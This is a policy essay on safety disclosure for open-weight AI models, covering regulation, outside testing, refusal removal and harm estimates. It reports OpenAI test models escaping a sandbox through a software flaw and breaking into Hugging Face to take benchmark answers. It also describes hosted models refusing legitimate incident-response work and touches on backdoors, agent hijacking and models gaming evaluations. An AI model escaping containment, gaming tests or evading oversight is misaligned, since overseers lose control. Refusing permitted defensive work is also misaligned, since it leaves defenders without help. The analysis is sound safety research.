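Ordinary users benefit much more from refusals. Most of them run the model unmodified, often inside somebody else's app. A teenager who asks about self-harm, or a person who asks for a weapon recipe in a moment of anger, gets a different answer from a model trained to refuse. This training can matter a great deal to them, even when it hardly changes what a ransomware gang or a hostile government can do.

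## What developers disclose and what outside tests can recover

Outsiders can assess how much protection a model's weights contain by reading the developer's account or testing the model. But few developers of open-weight models publish evaluations designed for models that outsiders can alter, and outside tests can recover only part of the missing information.

### How common undocumented releases are

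*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a review published by the research organisation RAND, examined 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 through April 2026. It compared the developers' evaluation practices with four standards, which it calls proportional evaluation approaches. One family met all four, and most met none.

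The standards respond to risks specific to open weights. Developers designed most existing tests for closed models, so the tests miss those risks. The most obvious risk is tampering. Casper, who also worked on the RAND review, and colleagues argue that developers need to test models after somebody has altered them, not just in their original state.

The review shows that evaluations suited to open weights are rare, but not that most releases are undocumented. A model family that met none of the standards may still have come with ordinary safety scores.

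The review also counts each model family once, however many people use it. CAISI found that in its first month, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had only 10% as many downloads as DeepSeek-R1 and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss at the same age. By those figures, gpt-oss, which has a detailed safety account, had more than twice as many downloads as R1, whose technical report mentions none of the five safeguards Casper and colleagues looked for. Well-documented models could therefore make up a much larger share of downloads than of releases.

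*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 for how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two averages cover different groups of companies because the index added Alibaba and DeepSeek in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the five open-weight developers it scored did better on average than the eight closed ones, both overall and in every domain. But one company can strongly affect an average of five, since a single score of 95 contributes 19 points to it. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* describes DeepSeek and Meta, two of the best-known open developers, as quite opaque. The index also covers subjects such as copyright and energy use, so a company can score well without explaining how it made its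 models safe.

Neither count covers models released after April 2026, and practice has been mixed since then. For example, Thinking Machines published its tests of Inkling, while Z.ai published no safety results for GLM-5.2. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) had found that safety practices varied widely between developers and between countries, and that there was no widely adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly.

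### What the law requires

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires a public safety account with every open-weight release.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Providers must normally prepare technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. A provider is exempt from both duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, architecture and information on how to use it. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

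This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations has such risk. Tse and colleagues note that providers of these models must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity protections, even if the licence is open.

A capable model can fall below that threshold. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each weight the model uses, and many large models use only a small part of their weights for any one token. A model that uses 32 billion weights at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about

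6 × 32 billion × 30 trillion = 5.8 × 10^24 operations

That is a little over half the threshold. A model below the threshold has the extra duties only if the European Commission designates it as having systemic risk.

A provider can also do the testing and documentation that the Act requires while showing researchers and the public little of it, because much of the documentation is for regulators.

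SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish more but covers fewer models. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report when it releases the model, whether or not the weights are open. If the developer's annual revenue is above $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk.

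That revenue limit excludes some important open-weight developers. Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, and has doubled every year since 2022. If it keeps doubling, it will pass $500 million in 2028.

The US federal government's voluntary review of new frontier models reportedly excludes open-weight models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that US-made open-weight models were exempt. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported a similar plan the same day in August. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks the exclusion also covers Chinese models.

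Outsiders can't check the exact scope of the AI testing framework. The White House finalised it in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

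MacCarthy argues against the exemption by citing Meta's plan to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, the successor to the closed model Muse Spark 1.1. MacCarthy sees no reason why that decision should exempt the newer model from the testing a closed one would face. A review that measures what an open model can do after its refusals are removed is still useful, since many attackers would use that version. Attackers can remove safeguards, so the common objection that testing them is pointless is reasonable if a review only checks refusals.

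Many of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. Tse and colleagues report that China's national cybersecurity standards committee has called on model providers and open-source communities to develop shared rules, inform users of the risks and specify prohibited uses. These recommendations address the whole ecosystem and do not require developers to publish a particular set of test results.

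### Kimi K2.5: a technical paper but no safety evaluation

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in early 2026 without a safety evaluation but published other documentation. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) found a technical paper, a model card and an adequate description of the hardware, but no code or code documentation. Moonshot published the weights under a modified version of the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence.

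Someone could therefore learn a lot about how Moonshot built K2.5 without learning how often it would help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Counting model cards is a poor way to measure safety disclosure because a card can be long and useful to engineers and still leave out everything a safety evaluator needs.

Outside tests of an earlier model give only limited clues about K2.5. CAISI evaluated K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. K2 Thinking scored 50.5% on one hacking benchmark, against 36.7% for DeepSeek V3.1, and the two tied at 40% on another. CAISI judged K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on the DeepSeek model overall. The published findings included no test of whether K2 Thinking refused requests about weapons.

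Capability results carry over to a successor better than refusal results do. A developer seldom releases a new flagship model that is much less capable than the last, so K2 Thinking's scores are a rough minimum for K2.5's. Refusals can become stronger or weaker with each round of training, so even a thorough refusal test of K2 Thinking would have been weak evidence about K2.5.

CAISI also tested for political censorship, which Moonshot had an obvious reason not to advertise. It measured how often the model's answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. The rate was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI found this behaviour because it knew what to look for and asked in several languages.

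Moonshot disclosed more about a later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, describing the cyberattack material it had removed and how much this lowered the model's hacking score. A company can publish a useful safety account for one release and none for another, so its record is only a rough guide to what it did for a model it has not described.

### What outsiders can find from the weights

Some of the missing information is easy to recover by running the model, and some is not in the weights at all.

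| Safety fact | How outsiders can investigate it | What they may still not know |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Run standard and private tests | Whether better tools or prompts would raise the scores |
| How often it refuses | Send harmful requests in several subjects and languages | How it responds to subjects and wordings nobody tried |
| Which model it descends from | Compare its weights with those of known models | The answer, if somebody has disguised the copy well |
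| How dangerous it could become | Remove its refusals and retrain it | What a richer or more skilled attacker could achieve |
| What data the developer filtered | Test for gaps in its knowledge and try to fill them | What the developer removed, how much and why |
| Hidden behaviours | Search for triggers and examine its internal processing | Whether they have missed one |
| Failures the developer already knows about | Try to find them again | Incidents that left no trace in the weights |

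GLM-5.2 is a good example of how much outsiders can recover quickly. Z.ai reported no results for hacking, resistance to agent hijacking or safeguards. CAISI measured all three in an assessment dated 22 days after the release.

In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read while it works, such as an email, a calendar event or a document. CAISI tried 31 published attacks, and none of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used a program to search for new attacks, and GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models tested, though fewer than the closed US models. Z.ai had left out a result that would have made its model look good, so an undisclosed result isn't necessarily a bad one.

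Outside tests can also correct a developer's claims. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI used a private software engineering test, which the model could not have memorised, and found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the older Opus 4.6.

But CAISI also relied on information from Z.ai. For the mathematics tests, it used a prompt that Z.ai had published. Scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt, so an evaluator who didn't have it would have underestimated the model. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's benchmark results to check that it was running GLM-5.2 correctly. Even simple capability tests are less reliable when the developer publishes nothing.

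Refusal rates are easy to measure for a particular set of requests but hard to generalise to others. In *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) tested five open-weight models, with 12 billion to 70 billion weights, in 4,200 interactions across seven subjects. Each scenario had one version that asked the model to identify a harm and another that asked it to help commit it. The models complied 14.7% of the time on human trafficking and 85.7% on the design of surveillance systems.

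A single model's compliance also varied widely by subject. Mistral Nemo provided surveillance designs every time but complied with only 26.7% of trafficking requests. Bugaud found that harmful requests could get past safety training when they looked like engineering problems. Compliance varied by as much as 84.4 percentage points within one subject. For example, a good result on a few hacking requests is therefore weak evidence about other hacking requests and weaker evidence about biology.

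Small tests add statistical uncertainty. If a model refuses all 30 requests in a test, it could still comply with almost 10% of similar requests, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 300 refusals out of 300, that upper limit falls to about 1%. Adding more requests does not help if they all resemble each other and real attackers ask differently.

### Finding the worst case costs more

CAISI tried to bypass GLM-5.2's refusals using only prompts, without removing the refusals from the weights. It describes its results as a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse. Tse and colleagues say the same limit applies to ordinary tests in general.

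Some evidence suggests that the gap in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards intact and one without them grows as models get larger. If so, ordinary tests become less informative about misuse as models become more capable.

What outsiders can test depends on which attacker they want to imitate. Tse and colleagues describe four types:

- **Ordinary users** rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools.
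- **Skilled developers** fine-tune or edit a model on a single machine.
- **Professional teams** can retrain the whole model and build better software around it.
- **Well-resourced actors** have expertise, private data and computing power comparable to a developer's own.

A university group can imitate the first two, and a government institute or a large security company can probably imitate the third. The developer is usually best placed to imitate the fourth. Anthropic's team removed GLM-5.3's refusals for about $4,400, whereas OpenAI designed its worst-case test of gpt-oss around an attacker who could spend millions.

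OpenAI could also compare gpt-oss with a version of its closed model o3 that did not refuse, which most outsiders could not have obtained. On a test of practical knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's leading closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). With a gap this small, a few refusals by the comparison model could reverse the ranking.

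Getting an altered model to answer is much easier than finding out whether the answer would work. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon, research director of the non-profit CivAI, asked a Chinese open-weight model with its refusals removed how to make poliovirus, and it answered. This confirms that somebody had removed the refusals but doesn't show whether the instructions were correct.

Developers smaller than OpenAI can also run some of these tests. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of medium-sized open-weight models, describes weapons tests on versions whose refusals the researchers had removed by editing the weights. The altered models produced realistic-looking recipes, but none of those examined contained enough information to build a weapon at home or added anything to what was already on the web. The researchers also found fewer refusals in a less widely used language, but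 still judged the models safe to release.

The Apertus researchers also stated their assumptions. Their attacker was moderately sophisticated, worked at home and learned by asking the model questions. They left out biological weapons because making them requires specialised equipment, and nuclear weapons because the components are hard to obtain. Because the report describes these assumptions, outsiders can object that some attackers do have access to a laboratory, and can run the missing test themselves.

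The *Beam Model Technical Report* explains the developer's decision on chemical weapons. The developer, which also used an outside evaluation, found that Beam knew about as much chemistry as other open-weight models and that its knowledge stayed at the level of public science. It concluded that the model did not increase the scale, sophistication or accessibility of harmful activity. As with Inkling, matching other open models is reassuring only if somebody has tested those models carefully.

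### Filtered data, hidden behaviours and known failures

A model may do badly on questions about dangerous viruses because the developer filtered the subject out of the training data, because the data never contained much about it, or because the model learned the answers but doesn't give them. Fine-tuning can help separate the last explanation from the other two. If a few training steps bring out the answers, the model had probably learned them already. If it still does badly after thousands of steps, as the filtered models in the Deep Ignorance experiment did, it probably never learned them.

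An outsider can't learn from fine-tuning whether the gap was deliberate, which documents the developer removed, or whether the filter covered related subjects. Even a full description of the filter would leave some uncertainty. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether models can acquire dangerous abilities from harmless data that a filter lets through.

Hidden behaviours are even harder for outside testers to find. One example is a backdoor, a behaviour that someone has trained a model to show only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10^20 possible sequences, and a tester who tried a billion different ones at random would have a one-in-100-billion chance of finding it. A tester who has the weights can improve those odds by examining the model's internal processing, but a search that finds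 nothing doesn't prove that the model has no backdoor.

Publishing the training data would not solve the problem of hidden backdoors today. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) discusses the possibility that researchers will develop a scanning method that significantly helps find backdoors in data. Such a method would make open training data much more valuable to users. A developer's safety account may also omit a backdoor because the developer does not know about it. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models are often modified in many stages by different people, any of whom could introduce one.

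Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Tse and colleagues report that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Beam's developer audited its model for several kinds of deliberate misbehaviour, including evading oversight, concealing capabilities and sabotaging evaluations. Outsiders can run similar audits on open weights, but they may not know which versions of the tests the model was trained on. A model trained on a test may pass it without being any safer.

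The developer's own experience with a model is the hardest information for outsiders to recover. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's systems because the company running the test had misconfigured the test. Meta made the model publicly available on 9 July 2026 and disclosed the incident on 5 August, as MacCarthy recounts. Muse Spark 1.1 is a closed model, but open weights would not have revealed the incident. An outsider might have found that the model was capable of such behaviour, but only the people involved in the test or the affected company could have reported that it had already happened.

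### Most outside tests come too late to stop a release

CAISI published its results for K2 Thinking 36 days after release and its results for GLM-5.2 after 22 days. This is fast for careful testing, but at the rate gpt-oss reached, three million downloads a month, people would download a model about 2.2 million times in 22 days. If the tests then found a serious danger, the developer could not recall those copies.

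Models also need to be tested again after they are changed. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training data, the later training, the tools the model can use or the way it is released. Outsiders who fine-tune a model may not run any of these tests. They can also upload the altered model without the original's use restrictions. Someone who downloads it may have neither the original safety account nor any tests of the altered version.

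Kimi K3 was an exception. UK AISI / CAISI tested its hacking abilities in the eleven days between its launch as a hosted model and the planned release of its weights, when Moonshot could still have delayed the release or changed the model. Eleven days is enough to run a set of hacking tests, but probably not to imitate a well-funded attacker who retrains the model, and certainly not to run a laboratory trial with novices. A developer that wants outsiders to investigate those dangers before release has to give them more time or share its own test results as a starting point.

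## How missing safety details change the danger

Publishing safety training details doesn't change the model's weights, so omitting the details affects the danger only by changing what people do, such as whether a company adds a filter to its product or how soon a security team starts to prepare. Omitting them could even reduce the danger, if they would help misusers more than everyone else.

### Companies that overestimate the protections

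A company that builds on an open-weight model has to decide which protections to add. For example, a company moving its email assistant from OpenAI's o4-mini to gpt-oss-120b can work out from the model card that one type of planted instruction would succeed in 22% of cases instead of 8%. It might then require a person to approve each message. Without those figures, it may assume the two models are about equally safe, and its customers could lose data to someone who hides an instruction in an email.

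Vague safety documentation helps little. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Three quarters had safety fields in their documentation, but these often gave only a broad warning such as "may generate harmful content", without the test method, the failures observed or the conditions under which safeguards fail. Many cards also omit whether the developer trained the model on another model's answers, so companies using the model can't tell which other model's refusals or flaws it has inherited.

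Test results are especially useful to companies that fine-tune the model. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and standard evaluations often miss the change, as *Beyond the Binary* points out. A company that has the developer's scores and test method can rerun the same tests after fine-tuning and see how the scores have changed. Because many products share a few base models, one undisclosed flaw can cause failures in all of them.

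One experiment gives some idea of how people choose AI systems without such information. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, asked 330 people to make 30 decisions each, such as whether a hotel review was fake. They could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. People who saw only the systems' names picked bad ones about as often as chance would predict. When six or nine of the ten were bad, they underestimated the number, and experience barely corrected their estimates. Showing each system's accuracy improved people's choices enough to offset a doubling of bad systems from three to six, even though some accurate systems had other defects.

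The participants were members of the public, and the hidden information was about accuracy and training data, not safety. A company with engineers can test a model before using it, but may stop testing too early. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a small study by companies with a commercial interest, found that two of three open-weight models looked about as safe as a closed one on standard tests but not on harder ones.

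In the earlier worked example, the missing safety details caused 10 units of harm a year. Suppose 1,000 companies each build a product on the model, and each product without extra protection causes 0.05 units of harm a year. If the release includes a usable account of the safety training, 700 companies add the protection, but without one only 500 do. The 200 additional unprotected products cause 200 × 0.05 = 10 units of harm a year.

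### Defenders who learn late what to prepare for

Security teams, software makers and firms that screen orders for synthetic DNA need to know what people misusing AI can now do, and they can learn this early from a developer's worst-case test. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that, before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI found that DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well as its own model on practical biology troubleshooting. The best models scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A DNA firm that read this in August 2025 had reason to stop counting on customers' inexperience to prevent misuse, whichever model they used.

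The harm from missing safety details depends on how quickly someone else supplies them. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 appeared 22 days after the model's release. In the worked example, defenders use the model to avert 60 units of harm a year. If they could do nothing useful for those 22 days, the delay would cause a one-time loss of 60 × 22/365, or 3.6 units of averted harm. Some defenders would start work anyway, so the loss would probably be smaller. The delay could be much longer for results that outsiders struggle to reproduce, such as what a well-funded group could do after retraining the model.

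Publishing even complete safety details on the same day as the weights gives defenders no head start. They gain more from seeing the results earlier or from testing the model themselves, as Z.ai's security partners did with GLM-5.3.

### Developers who can't copy or correct the methods

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes careful selection of training data as a state-of-the-art way to keep models safe when people modify them. Other developers can use that finding because researchers published how they filtered the data and attacked the resulting models. If a company had kept the same finding private, outsiders might have noticed that its model lacked much knowledge of dangerous viruses, but they wouldn't have known how to build another like it.

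When a developer describes its safety methods only in part, other developers have to guess the rest. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data worked well in the Deep Ignorance experiment but achieved little in gpt-oss, and model cards often lack the details needed to work out why. Another developer may copy the weaker version, or pay for a long training run to find out which one works.

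A developer that publishes nothing about its safety training also misses out on criticism. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), which is about models that companies use in-house, points out that outside experts can look for weaknesses in safeguards once they know what the safeguards are. Almost all the harm from missing this criticism comes through later models, which end up less safe than they could have been, and the weights already released become no more dangerous.

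### Less pressure to test at all

A worst-case test costs money, may delay the release and can produce an embarrassing result. A developer that expects to publish the result has a reason to run the test properly and fix any problems. If nobody expects the developer to report on its testing, it can skip the test without losing anything.

Developers currently face little outside pressure, and few run the evaluations that Paskov and colleagues recommend for open weights. *Beyond the Binary* cites Meta, which by July 2025 had released its most advanced open-weight models without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework. Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether Meta had applied it. After minimal evaluation, one company can also release the weights of a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

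Other industries offer some evidence that disclosure changes behaviour. Erlei and colleagues cite research finding that prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and drew customers to cleaner ones. They also cite public report cards in healthcare, which changed how providers behaved but gave them a reason to avoid high-risk patients. Casper and colleagues worry about a similar problem in AI, where developers have an incentive to pass evaluations with superficial safeguards if there are no common tests of altered models.

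This pressure matters for a rule or custom that covers future releases, though it can't change a model that is already trained. Suppose one model in 50 has a hidden danger that would cause 2,000 units of harm, and a proper test would catch half of these models before release. If every developer ran the test, it would prevent an average of 20 units of harm per release (2,000 × 1/50 × 1/2). That is twice the yearly harm from the unprotected products.

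### What silence reveals about the weights

A missing account is also evidence about how the developer made the model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all developers do thorough safety work and half do little. Thorough developers publish a usable account 60% of the time. The others do so only 10% of the time, since they have less to report. If a developer publishes no account, the probability that it did little safety work is

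(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 69%

The developer's silence has raised the probability that it was careless from 50% to 69%. Suppose that a release adds 20 units of harm a year if the developer was thorough and 80 if it wasn't. An outsider would expect 50 units before looking for an account of the safety training and about 62 after finding none. But the weights add 20 or 80 whether or not anybody looks. If a careless developer admitted its carelessness the next day, the outsider's estimate would rise to 80, while the actual danger would stay the same, or fall slightly if companies took precautions.

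How strongly silence suggests that a developer did little safety work depends on how often careful developers publish an account of theirs. Silence would raise the probability of little safety work to just 53% if careful developers published an account 20% of the time, but to 95% if they did so 95% of the time. Few developers report worst-case tests, so not reporting one is weak evidence about any particular developer. A missing safety evaluation is more suspicious when the developer has documented everything else at length, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.5.

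Economists argue that buyers should take a seller's silence about quality as a bad sign. If sellers can prove their quality at no cost, the best one will do so. Buyers will then think less of those who stay silent, so the next best will disclose too, and so on until only the worst remain silent. Erlei and colleagues note that this process often stops partway, because sellers disclose selectively and delay or bury bad news. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* similarly predicts that developers will be reluctant to publish stress tests that expose weak safeguards.

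Safety details can also be missing by accident. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of unannounced changes to AI companies' safety frameworks, describes how people who write a list of changes record the ones they intended and leave out those they didn't notice. Such omissions need not favour the company.

A developer may also stay silent because it is ahead of its rivals. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) analyses a mathematical model of a laboratory that has proof of a dangerous ability and can warn the public. Defenders would use the warning to protect themselves, but a rival might infer that the laboratory has made progress and speed up its own research. A laboratory with a valuable lead has more to lose if rivals speed up, so it withholds warnings more often. The argument fits closed models better than open ones, because a rival that has the weights can measure the model's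 abilities directly. It could still explain why a developer stays silent before a release.

### The case for withholding details

Some safety details could help people misuse a model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that the technical details that let researchers reproduce a system can also help malicious actors reproduce parts of it. For example, if a developer publishes its exact data filter, including a list of the documents it removed, an attacker can see which documents to put back.

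The computing needed to retrain a filtered model can be cheap. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether finding the right training data is a serious obstacle for attackers, but if it is, publishing a list of what the developer filtered out would remove much of the protection that filtering provides. Details about how the developer trained the model to refuse requests are less sensitive, because attackers can remove refusals without those details.

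A polished account of safety training can also create false confidence. Critics use the term "safetywashing" for publishing impressive measures that do little to make a product safer. In the example with 1,000 companies, 500 add protection when they have no account to read. If 100 of them didn't add it because they read a reassuring but misleading account, the result would be 5 more units of harm a year than if nothing had been published.

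People may also ignore or misuse accurate information. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that compulsory nutrition labels and privacy notices often fail to inform anyone, though they expect companies that build on AI models to be more capable readers than ordinary consumers. In an experiment by Erlei and colleagues, some participants could see which AI system was right 90% of the time but handed over only 58% of their decisions.

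### What developers can publish safely

These objections apply much more to some details than to others. A developer can ask whether a detail would save someone misusing the model any work that the weights don't already save. Most test results would not, because anyone with the weights can run similar tests.

| Detail | Who needs it | What a misuser could gain | How to share it |
|---|---|---|---|
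| Refusal rates by subject and language | Companies that build on the model | Very little | Publicly |
| Known failures and untested dangers | Companies and defenders | A weak point they could probably find anyway | Publicly, without a working attack |
| Worst-case scores and the attacker imagined | Defenders and governments | A hint about which model to choose | Publicly, as a summary |
| Subjects filtered and share of data removed | Other developers | A rough idea of what is missing | Publicly |
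| Exact filters and lists of removed documents | Researchers who study filtering | A guide to restoring the knowledge | With vetted researchers |
| Attack prompts and hostile training data | Other safety testers | A ready-made attack | With vetted testers |

The hardest decision is how much to publish about a model's known failures. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often keep it secret until the maker has fixed it. A developer can't fix every copy of an open-weight model, so keeping a failure secret for a long time doesn't protect people already using the model. The developer can instead describe the failure in general terms, so that companies can add a filter, and leave out the exact prompt that triggers it.

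Anthropic made a similar distinction when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. Ding describes how the company published summaries of the model's test results but reported unpatched flaws privately to the people who could fix them. Ding's analysis also suggests that having a confidential channel alongside public warnings can make each public warning less likely to spur a rival. For sensitive data, Solaiman and colleagues point to existing frameworks for giving researchers controlled access.

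Developers may eventually be able to prove that they excluded certain data from training without revealing their training data. Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic methods for doing this, but for now the methods require too much computation to be practical for large models.

Developers can best prevent false confidence by publishing the limits of their tests along with the results. Chae and colleagues propose a template that favours concrete failures under realistic misuse over statements of principle. Tse and colleagues want developers to state in model cards whether safety monitoring covers a model's full reasoning or only its final answer, and which risks remain. A company that reads that nobody tested a model with children has a reason to test it with them before selling it to schools.

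### Small for deliberate misuse, larger for accidents

People who deliberately misuse a model gain almost as much from an undocumented one as from a documented one. In the worked example, publishing the weights adds 40 units of harm a year, while withholding the safety training details adds at most 3.6 units by delaying defenders. Withholding the details could even reduce harm. If publishing them in full, including the exact filters, made attackers 5% more effective, it would add 5 units to the 100 they already cause and prevent only 3.6. Publishing the test results but not the filters would keep most of the benefit and avoid most of the added harm.

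The missing account of the model's safety training can matter much more for accidents. With a usable account, 300 of the 1,000 companies leave their products unprotected, which causes 15 units of harm a year. Without one, 500 do, which causes 25. If the companies would otherwise have built the same products on an equally safe, well-documented model, 15 of those 25 units would have happened anyway, and the missing account causes all 10 units that the release adds.

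| Harm added in the first year | By publishing the weights | By withholding the details |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | 40 units | At most 3.6 units |
| Accidents, if companies would otherwise use an equally safe, documented model | None | 10 units |
| Accidents, if companies would otherwise not build the products | 15 units | 10 units |

How much the missing details matter compared with the weights depends on how capable the model is. If it could help someone start a pandemic, the possible harm from misuse would be much greater than that from faulty products, and publishing the weights would matter much more than leaving out the details. The details matter most, by comparison, when the model is no better than existing open ones.

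No study has measured how missing safety details affect misuse or accidents. Chae and colleagues list this as a question for future work and suggest comparing misuse rates across models with better and worse documentation. They warn that cause and effect would be hard to establish, because developers who write good documentation may also build safer models.

The effect on companies would be easier to measure. Researchers could give the same model to two randomly chosen groups of companies, give the safety training details to only one group, and compare the protections each group added. If the details raised the share of companies adding protections from 50% to 70%, a study with about 90 companies in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

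## What not releasing would cost

Keeping a model's weights private can also leave people less safe, because defenders and safety researchers may lack a tool they need. How much they lose depends on their alternatives. If an earlier open-weight model or supervised access to a closed one would have been enough, releasing the new model adds little benefit.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate an attack on its own systems. The attacker turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models that had escaped from a test.

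According to OpenAI (2026), the attack began while the company was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of exploit-building tasks called ExploitGym. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. To find the upper limit of their abilities, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left off the filters that protect its public products.

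The test environment had no direct internet access. The models could only install software packages, through a program called Artifactory. They used a lot of computing power looking for a way out and found a flaw in Artifactory that its maker hadn't known about. They used the flaw to move through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access, then inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test. OpenAI thinks they were fixated on solving ExploitGym and had no wider aim.

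Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attacker uploading a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the software Hugging Face uses to process datasets. The attacker then took control of servers, collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. It reached some internal datasets, and OpenAI later established that its own models had taken test solutions from the production database. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the models it hosts for the public.

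Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because it uses a language model to sort security alerts. Its team then had to reconstruct the attacker's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried hosted models, but the work involved submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Fortune (2026), the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

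The team switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on Hugging Face's own hardware. They used it to work out the timeline, identify the credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the attack data left the company.

At that point Hugging Face still didn't know who was responsible. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and OpenAI traced the attack on Artifactory three days later. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

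### Whether Hugging Face needed GLM-5.2

The incident is good evidence that defenders sometimes need an open-weight model, but weaker evidence that they needed GLM-5.2. The model was only a month old, and CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. If Z.ai had kept it private, Hugging Face would presumably have tried an older open-weight model.

Nobody has repeated the investigation with an older model, but a test by the security consultancy SRLabs gives some idea of what a weaker one can do. A small Qwen model running on a Mac laptop searched the code of two apps for flaws and reported about as many as Claude Opus 4.6 did. The findings may not have been equally good, and SRLabs concluded that local models work well only with the right software around them. But sorting a log is mostly careful reading, which is easier than inventing an exploit, so an older model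 might have managed it with more delays and mistakes.

Vetted access to a closed model would have solved the problem of refusals if Hugging Face had arranged it in advance. OpenAI added the company only after the attack to its trusted access programme, which gives approved defenders more use of its models' hacking abilities. Vetted access also means sending the evidence to somebody else. If Hugging Face had used OpenAI's service, it would have given a record of the attack, including stolen credentials, to the company whose models had carried it out.

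*Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes similar refusals, when a team's request for a security scan of a program called OpenWorker triggered the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Providers could reduce this problem by getting better at recognising defenders. Hugging Face told them about its experience and stressed that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other companies to have a capable model tested and ready on their own hardware before an attack.

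For a small company, the hardware may be the obstacle. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) mentions software that runs GLM-5.2 in about 25 gigabytes of memory by reading most of the weights from disk as it needs them. An ordinary workstation can run the model this way, but slowly, which is a problem when an attacker is still in the network.

The missing safety details could have mattered here too, because an attacker can hijack an investigator's AI by hiding instructions in the text it reads. Z.ai had published nothing about how well GLM-5.2 resists such hijacking, and CAISI's reassuring results came out only on 8 July, about a week before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. A company attacked in June would have had to use the model without that information.

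### Finding flaws faster than anyone fixes them

Defenders can also use a capable model to find flaws in software before criminals do. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, its disclosure ledger (*披露账本*) listed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including 1,097 rated high or critical. The oldest dated from 1981. Axios reports that Z.ai attributes these finds to its GLM models in general, although people often credit them all to GLM-5.3.

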